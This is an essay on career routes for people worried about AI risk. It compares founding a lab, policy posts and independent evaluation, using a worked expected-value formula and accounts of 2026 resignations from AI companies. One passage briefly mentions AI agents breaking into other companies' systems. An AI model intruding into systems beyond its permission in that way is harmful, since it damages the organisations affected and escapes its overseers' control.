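| Best and colleagues | Officials and organisations that buy the same items | Prices | 39% of the variation |
| Lang and colleagues | The same mission chiefs in different countries | Loan conditions | 6% more for one standard deviation of personal bias |

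The 60% and 6% in the table come from different kinds of comparison, so they don't show that founders matter ten times as much as mission chiefs. The 60% compares a company that has lost its founder with one that has not, while the 6% compares a demanding mission chief with an average one. If the IMF left a mission chief's post empty, the effect might be much larger than 6%.

How much a share of variation matters depends on how much variation there is. If the price of a box of pens ranged from $5 to $50 across Russian offices, 39% of the variation would matter a lot, but it would matter very little if every office paid within 1% of the same price.

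None of the studies measures the direction of a technology. Bertrand and Schoar come closest by measuring research spending, but a company can double its research budget without changing what it studies. There is no annual statistic on whether an AI developer waited for better safeguards or chose a less dangerous design. Even if there were, people would disagree about which changes were improvements, whereas nearly everyone prefers economic growth to decline.

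### When individuals matter more

Individuals seem to matter more where few others can stop them. Jones and Olken found strong effects for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, and none for 15 autocrats whose countries had parties. IMF mission chiefs' leanings had no clear effect on loans to close allies of the United States, the fund's largest shareholder. Lang and colleagues think this is because powerful governments intervene when a decision matters to them and otherwise leave the staff alone.

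Easterly and Pennings dispute the difference between autocracies and democracies. They found that leaders outside democracies were no more likely than democratic ones to have a clear effect on growth. Berry and Fowler mostly agree with Jones and Olken, since they found little evidence of an effect in countries that had always been democracies. But they suggest that elections may produce leaders of similar quality, in which case democratic leaders could be powerful even though replacing one would make little difference.

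This possibility applies to any post, however much power it carries.

People also have more effect on what they decide directly than on distant results. Berry and Fowler found that American governors affected their states' revenue and property crime, but found no evidence of an effect on incomes or employment. Mission chiefs influenced loan conditions on taxes and privatisation, which vary from loan to loan, but not those on debt, which nearly every programme includes in a standard form.

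These studies do not establish that individuals matter more in young organisations. Becker and Hvide studied only fairly young companies, so their results cannot show that founders matter less in old ones. An earlier version of *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, which covered just over 500 deaths, found strong effects both in very young companies and in those that had begun to mature. It is still plausible that a founder matters most at the start, before a company has routines and other people who know how to run it.

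### How far AI companies and AI policy posts fit

The heads of AI companies face few legal checks on what they train, and Anthropic's founders also face few checks from shareholders. Demis Hassabis has less freedom at Google DeepMind because Google owns it. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned, so they evidently thought he was hard to replace, though many also had shares to sell.

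Competition limits chief executives in a way it does not limit most autocrats, and any successor would face the same pressure. Individuals therefore probably have most effect on decisions that rivals cannot easily punish, such as what to publish, which safeguards to add and whether to release a product now or a few months later. For example, OpenAI might have waited until the following March to release ChatGPT if Altman had not ordered it to rush.

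Small laboratories built around one person's idea are more like the start-ups Becker and Hvide studied. If Ilya Sutskever left Safe Superintelligence, its investors could hire another good researcher but perhaps not one who believed in the same approach. LawZero might also lose its direction without Yoshua Bengio. By contrast, many of the people who could lead a frontier developer have worked at the same few companies, and they may make similar decisions once in charge.

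How much the holder matters varies more among government posts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department cut off access to two of Anthropic's models without a vote in Congress, so a different secretary could have made a large difference within days. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan had a lot of control over what they drafted, but much less over what agencies and the next administration did with it. The study of Washington lobbyists suggests that some of an adviser's influence may come from the politician who backs them.

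A government tester who runs a fixed set of tests is like a mission chief who adds the standard debt conditions. Another tester would probably report much the same results. Someone who decides what to test has more influence. So does someone who sets up a new institute, as Ian Hogarth did in Britain, because there are no routines to follow yet.

In the EU, an official who negotiates binding commitments with a developer has a job rather like a mission chief's. The official's own views may matter least in cases against OpenAI or Anthropic, because President Trump objects to EU action against American companies, so the Commission's leaders will watch those cases closely. UN staff are even less like mission chiefs, since they cannot withhold a loan from a country that ignores them.

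Departures from AI companies are poor natural experiments because people often leave over the decisions a researcher would want to study. Outside evaluators could provide a better experiment. If a US agency assigned them to companies at random for several years, as Anthropic has suggested, researchers could check whether some evaluators consistently found more serious risks than others.

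## How should a person or group choose between the routes?

A powerful post is still a bad choice for someone who is unlikely to get it, or whose successor would quickly undo the work. A simple way to compare the routes is to estimate four things and combine them:

Value of a route = chance of reaching a post that matters × difference made there × chance that it lasts − harm done

The difference a person makes is their counterfactual influence, which excludes anything the next candidate would also have done. It could be measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk. If someone's work cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, that work is worth 1 point.

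### An invented example

Suppose a researcher can either found an AI company or take a government job. All the numbers here are invented.

She has a 2% chance of taking her company to the frontier. If it gets there, her careful decisions would cut the risk by 1 point, but the extra competition would add 0.5 points by speeding up the race. If we assume for simplicity that she never loses control of the company and that it does no harm unless it reaches the frontier, founding it would cut the risk by an expected 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01 points.

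In government, she has a 20% chance of drafting an important rule. The rule would cut the risk by 0.2 points and has a 40% chance of surviving later governments. The policy route therefore cuts the risk by an expected 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.016 points, so she should choose it. But if her company would add only 0.1 points of risk by speeding up the race, founding cuts the risk by an expected 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 points and is the better choice. The two routes are equal if the company would add 0.2 points.

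Other changes matter just as much:

| What changes | Founding | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Acceleration costs 0.1 points, not 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| The chance of reaching the frontier is 4%, not 2% | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| The founder has only a 50% chance of keeping control | 0 | 0.016 |
| The rule has a 20% chance of surviving, not 40% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| A company that falls short of the frontier still adds 0.02 points | −0.010 | 0.016 |

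The founder falls short 98% of the time, so even a small harm in those cases outweighs the rare success. A company that never reaches the frontier can still do harm by bidding for scarce chips, attracting investors to AI and alarming its rivals.

### How well anyone knows the inputs

None of the 29 laboratories that researchers founded over two years is at the frontier today, but many are too young to judge. Even if each had a 10% chance of getting there, there would be about a 5% chance that all 29 failed. The record is therefore consistent with a 2% chance of success for each laboratory, but also with 1% or 5%.

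The harm from speeding up AI is harder to estimate. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka disagreed about how far ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how much risk people could remove in a week of preparation, which nobody has measured.

President Biden's main AI order lasted less than 15 months, while California's SB 53 is still in force, so a 40% chance that a policy survives is reasonable but little more than a guess. Nobody has measured how much any AI rule reduces the risk of catastrophe. If each of the three policy inputs could be half or double the figure in the example, the result could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.128 points.

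The example also assumes, too generously, that policy work does no harm. In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill leaked. Anthropic had been showing it privately to people in Washington, although the company had publicly opposed replacing stricter state laws with a weak federal one. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the bill would have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. The federal government could have halted a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and the order would have expired after 45 days. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part about state laws. An official who helped pass the original draft might have made the public less safe.

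The inputs are too uncertain for the difference between 0.010 and 0.016 to settle the choice. The formula is more useful for ruling out options and identifying what to check. Someone with no access to billions of dollars and no unusual technical idea has much less than a 2% chance of reaching the frontier, and can rule out founding a frontier developer. Someone with a rich backer should find out how long the money would last before arguing about acceleration.

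### Fit, time and keeping options open

Personal fit affects every input, and the effects multiply. Someone who is twice as likely as a colleague to get a post, does twice as much good there and makes changes that are twice as likely to last will have eight times the expected effect. That is much larger than the difference between the routes in the example, where policy beats founding by a factor of 1.6. Two people who agree about everything else should therefore probably choose differently if one is a gifted fundraiser who hates committees and the other is a patient drafter who hates selling.

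The right choice also depends on how much time is left before AI becomes very capable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If he is right, a company founded in 2027 would barely have time to build a respectable model, and many laws proposed that year would not yet be in force. People would do better to take posts where they can be useful within months, such as testing models or writing incident rules under existing law. Someone who expects to have ten years has time to spend two of them learning.

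This uncertainty is a reason to keep options open. Before joining Anthropic, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent several months choosing between the company, a new non-profit, and a university. In *Career update*, he commits to only one year because the field is changing so fast. A founder can hardly make such a short commitment after taking investors' money and persuading colleagues to leave their jobs.

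Officials can move more easily. In *Reflections on AISI*, a research director who left DeepMind for Britain's AISI calls it his favourite job so far and credits the institute with improving the government's understanding of AI risks. After two years he was leaving, for family reasons, to start a non-profit. Moving out of an AI company can be harder, because governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in one, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

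### How pay and loyalty bend judgement

Much of the pay at frontier developers comes as shares that employees receive only if they stay. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares were due, and that he said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Few people leave that early, and each further year of shares gives them a stronger financial reason not to conclude that the job is harmful. Until 2024 OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

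Some people think they can resist financial incentives. One Anthropic employee, commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that owning shares did not affect their decisions much. The employee had considered irrevocably giving away all the shares, mainly so that at least one person at the company would be visibly unbiased.

People can also fool themselves when no money is at stake. Bengio writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved. One expert in an 80,000 Hours survey would not be surprised if someone joined an AI company to learn, made friends there and came to think the risks were exaggerated without ever hearing a good argument for that view.

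At Anthropic, though, many staff seem to have stayed worried. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). But a person can be frightened of AI and still be biased about who should build it. Anthropic employees have a financial interest in believing that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, and fear of AI can strengthen that belief.

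Government has its own pressures, such as loyalty tests for political appointees and the hope of a later job at an AI company.

80,000 Hours advises people who join a company to keep friends outside it, save enough to be able to quit, and check regularly whether their role has changed. The same habits would help in government. It would also help to write down, before starting, what would be a good enough reason to leave.

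### What 80,000 Hours and its experts advise

80,000 Hours has advised on this choice since 2023. Its answer in its guide to frontier AI companies, which it substantially rewrote in August 2024 and still had online in September 2026, is "it's complicated". It considers some jobs in safety research, security and governance among the best available, but advises against most others, including sales, fundraising and making models more powerful, unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders. 80,000 Hours said that events at AI companies in the year after the guide's first version had made it more concerned about people working for them.

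The guide rejects the common excuse that somebody else would take a harmful job anyway. A company usually hires the applicant it expects to do the job best, so that person will probably do more of the harmful work than the runner-up would have. Fast hiring and high salaries also suggest that the companies are short of good people.

In the same month, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career ranking, above technical safety research. Its reasons included that there were more jobs, governments seemed readier to act, and industry was lobbying against new rules. It also argued that even a technical breakthrough would need rules to make every company use it. Five months later President Trump revoked Biden's order, so American readers who followed this advice found government less welcoming. The argument about making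 every company comply has held up better, because companies have since said that they cannot slow down alone.

80,000 Hours drew on several surveys for its advice. In the one it published in full, it asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should consider jobs that make AI more capable. Eleven replied, and they disagreed sharply. One thought the skills a junior employee gained would probably do more good than the job did harm. Another thought such work mainly hastened humanity's destruction, and that any influence over colleagues was trivial by comparison. A third favoured these jobs for very senior people who would press for safety, but opposed them for junior staff with the same plan.

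Much of the disagreement is about how much one person adds. One respondent noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the field by 1/6,000. If a year of the whole field's work added 1 point of catastrophe risk, that researcher would add less than 0.0002 points, far less than the 0.016 in the example. But the average conference author does not train frontier models. If a team of 60 did half of the important work, each researcher in it would add about 0.008 points.

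Eleven replies are too few to show what most experts think, and they date from before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. In autumn 2026, Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, urged more people to hold AI companies to account as journalists, campaigners or employees. He thinks this works partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys and leave.

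A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argues that academia has lost much of its ability to criticise AI companies independently and advise governments, and thinks 80,000 Hours has contributed to the problem. The commenter wants the charity to put jobs at those companies in a separate category with a warning.

### Leaving or staying in 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were locked in a race. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he expected competition to make it cut corners.

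Coxon concluded that no company could develop superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a joint slowdown, however hard its staff worked on safety. If he is right, starting another careful company would not help, because it would face the same competition.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes a trap many safety researchers feel they are in. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton joined METR. He doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier.

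Others left for different reasons. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches before he resigned around the start of October. Robinson is not especially worried about extinction, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, which quotes him at length. He objected that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism correct. According to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he said had no binding restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

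Evan Hubinger, who had been Benton's manager, stayed at Anthropic. He publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" and that the risk from present models was low, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He did not explain in that reply why he stays. In other posts, he has called Anthropic "very good", while reminding readers that he works there, and in *evhub's Shortform* he wrote that one of his team's main responsibilities was to find places where Anthropic might be making a mistake about safety.

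An outsider could not easily do that job, because much of the evidence is confidential. But a commenter on the same post suspected that the team would not challenge the core beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. A useful test would be whether the team has ever caused the company to delay or abandon something important.

On 8 October, Bengio called on people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He could benefit if researchers leave, because his non-profit, LawZero, needs them.

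The effect of his advice depends on how many people follow it. If one safety researcher leaves, the company can hire another, perhaps one who objects less. If hundreds leave together, the company may be unable to continue as before. Even the threat of leaving together can work, as it did for OpenAI's staff in November 2023. Staff who want a specific change, such as full access for evaluators, might achieve more by threatening to leave together than by resigning one at a time.

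Resigning can still attract attention. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown later that week. But employees of several frontier developers had already called in July for ways to pace AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the industry. Coxon may therefore have affected the timing of Amodei's call more than its content.

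Staying to object has risks too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin reports that the company gave each a different, weak reason and later referred to a larger breach of trust without explaining it.

### Is it wrong to help build something that may kill people?

Hubinger's estimate is not unusual. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%. Wiblin notes that Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

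Suppose someone thinks the risk is 10% and that it would fall to 9.99% if she joined a frontier developer. By the formula, she should join. She might still refuse because she does not want to help build the technology. Most people think it is worse to help cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and a getaway driver can't excuse himself on the grounds that the gang had another driver ready. 80,000 Hours takes a similar view of work that someone believes is harmful overall, even if the company would get it done without them.

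The lack of consent makes the objection stronger. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 10% risk of death if the patient understands the risk and agrees to it. AI companies impose their risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it, including many who may gain little from the technology.

The reply is that refusing may keep one person from being complicit but leave everyone else in more danger. People threatened by a badly built AI system would probably want careful researchers to work on it, however those researchers felt about taking part. This reply is convincing for some jobs, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, which reduces the danger even if the employer is reckless. It is much less convincing for the job of making the next model more powerful, because that work is itself harmful and its benefit depends on the company using its lead well.

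In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon compares the companies' reasoning to the pursuit of the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. He says each company sees a rival reaching for the ring, believes nobody can stop the rival, and concludes that it must get the ring first and use it safely. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls Anthropic's version of this reasoning circular and asks why an explosion of AI ability would be safer just because it began at Anthropic.

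Each company may be right about its rivals, but the race exists because they all reason this way. Someone who uses this argument to justify taking part should therefore work seriously for an agreement that would make taking part unnecessary, because without that work the argument is only an excuse.

Founding an AI company is harder to justify than working at one, because an engineer can say that the company would exist without her and a founder can't. But a founder has far more power to stop the company's work, unless investors and co-founders have taken that power away.

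These arguments assume that the danger from advanced AI is real. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told Olson that he doubts AI will improve itself explosively and expects bottlenecks that take years to solve. Someone who agrees with him has much less to justify when choosing a route.

### Independent evaluation as a third option

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research let people work on frontier models without building them. The jobs suit researchers who like finding faults, and experience at an AI company helps because evaluators need to know where to look. There are few jobs, but in a team of six, such as METR's at Anthropic, one good investigator can make a large difference to what the team finds.

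Evaluators cannot stop a model themselves, so their influence depends on someone else acting on what they find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator has a 30% chance of discovering a serious danger the company missed, and that the company or a government then has a 10% chance of changing course, which would cut the risk by 0.5 points. The job is worth 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015 points, almost the same as the policy job. If the policy route produced a law requiring companies to fix what evaluators find, and the 10% rose to 50%, the evaluator's job would be worth 0.075 points, five times as much.

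The work can also do harm. A favourable report may reassure customers and officials about a model that the evaluator had too little time or access to test properly. Evaluators have a reason to soften criticism, because they need companies to let them back in. Someone considering such a job should ask who pays for the work, whether the company can delete findings, and whether the evaluator has ever published something the company disliked. METR has done so, at least in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

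Government institutes offer similar work. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, is now chief technology officer of AISI, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*. AISI's staff depend less on companies for money, but ministers can change the institute's priorities.

### What funders and groups should do

A group can spread its people and money across several routes. If ten members apply for the same government post, at most one will get it, so the group gains little from the last few applications. The group also doesn't know whether governments will become willing to set strict rules. If they do, it will want people who can write those rules, but if they don't, company leaders will make most of the important decisions.

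Work on one route can also help the other. A careful company can show that a safeguard is affordable, which makes it easier for officials to require it. If a law then requires the safeguard everywhere, the careful company no longer loses money by using it.

These arguments justify backing both routes only if each does some good on balance. In the example, founding had a negative value if a company that fell short of the frontier added just 0.02 points of risk. Backing such a company increases the danger, so it does not work as a hedge. Funders also have to take acceleration more seriously than individuals do. The survey respondent who compared one researcher with 6,000 conference authors added that the argument does not apply to large funders, who can speed up a whole company.

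The cost of each route also matters. In early 2026, $50 million would have paid for about a day and a half of Anthropic's computing for research and internal use, but it is five times the annual budget of CAISI, the US testing centre. Most foundations are therefore too small to keep a company at the frontier, but they can pay for many evaluators, policy researchers and fellowships. If they want to support a founder, a project with a different technical approach, such as LawZero, is more affordable and less likely to intensify the existing race.

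Backing both routes creates conflicts of interest. A funder that owns shares in an AI company and also pays for policy fellows gains financially if those fellows treat the company leniently. Even if they don't, critics can use the connection to discredit their work, as Ben Buchanan's critics tried to do.

These organisations have personal as well as financial ties. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, as 80,000 Hours discloses in its guide. Joe Carlsmith also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, to help design Claude's character. He disclosed in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he had shared the announcement with both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. None of this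 shows that anyone gave dishonest advice, and Wiblin's recent criticism of Anthropic was severe. But an outsider who wants a second opinion on Anthropic may find that many of the experts are connected to it.

This problem is likely to grow because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the price of the November listing. If only 1% of that goes to AI safety, the field will receive more than $1 billion. Anthropic has also made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund, according to thezvi. Evaluators and policy groups could come to depend on Anthropic's share price while judging its models or proposing rules that would cut its profits.

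Funders can reduce these conflicts but not remove them. They can sell their shares in AI companies before paying for policy work, or let trustees with no stake choose the grants. They can give evaluators money for several years at once, so that a critical report does not threaten the next payment. They can publish their investments and family ties next to their grants. The best protection for an evaluator or policy group is to have several funders, including some who made their money outside AI, so that it can keep operating if any one of them withdraws.
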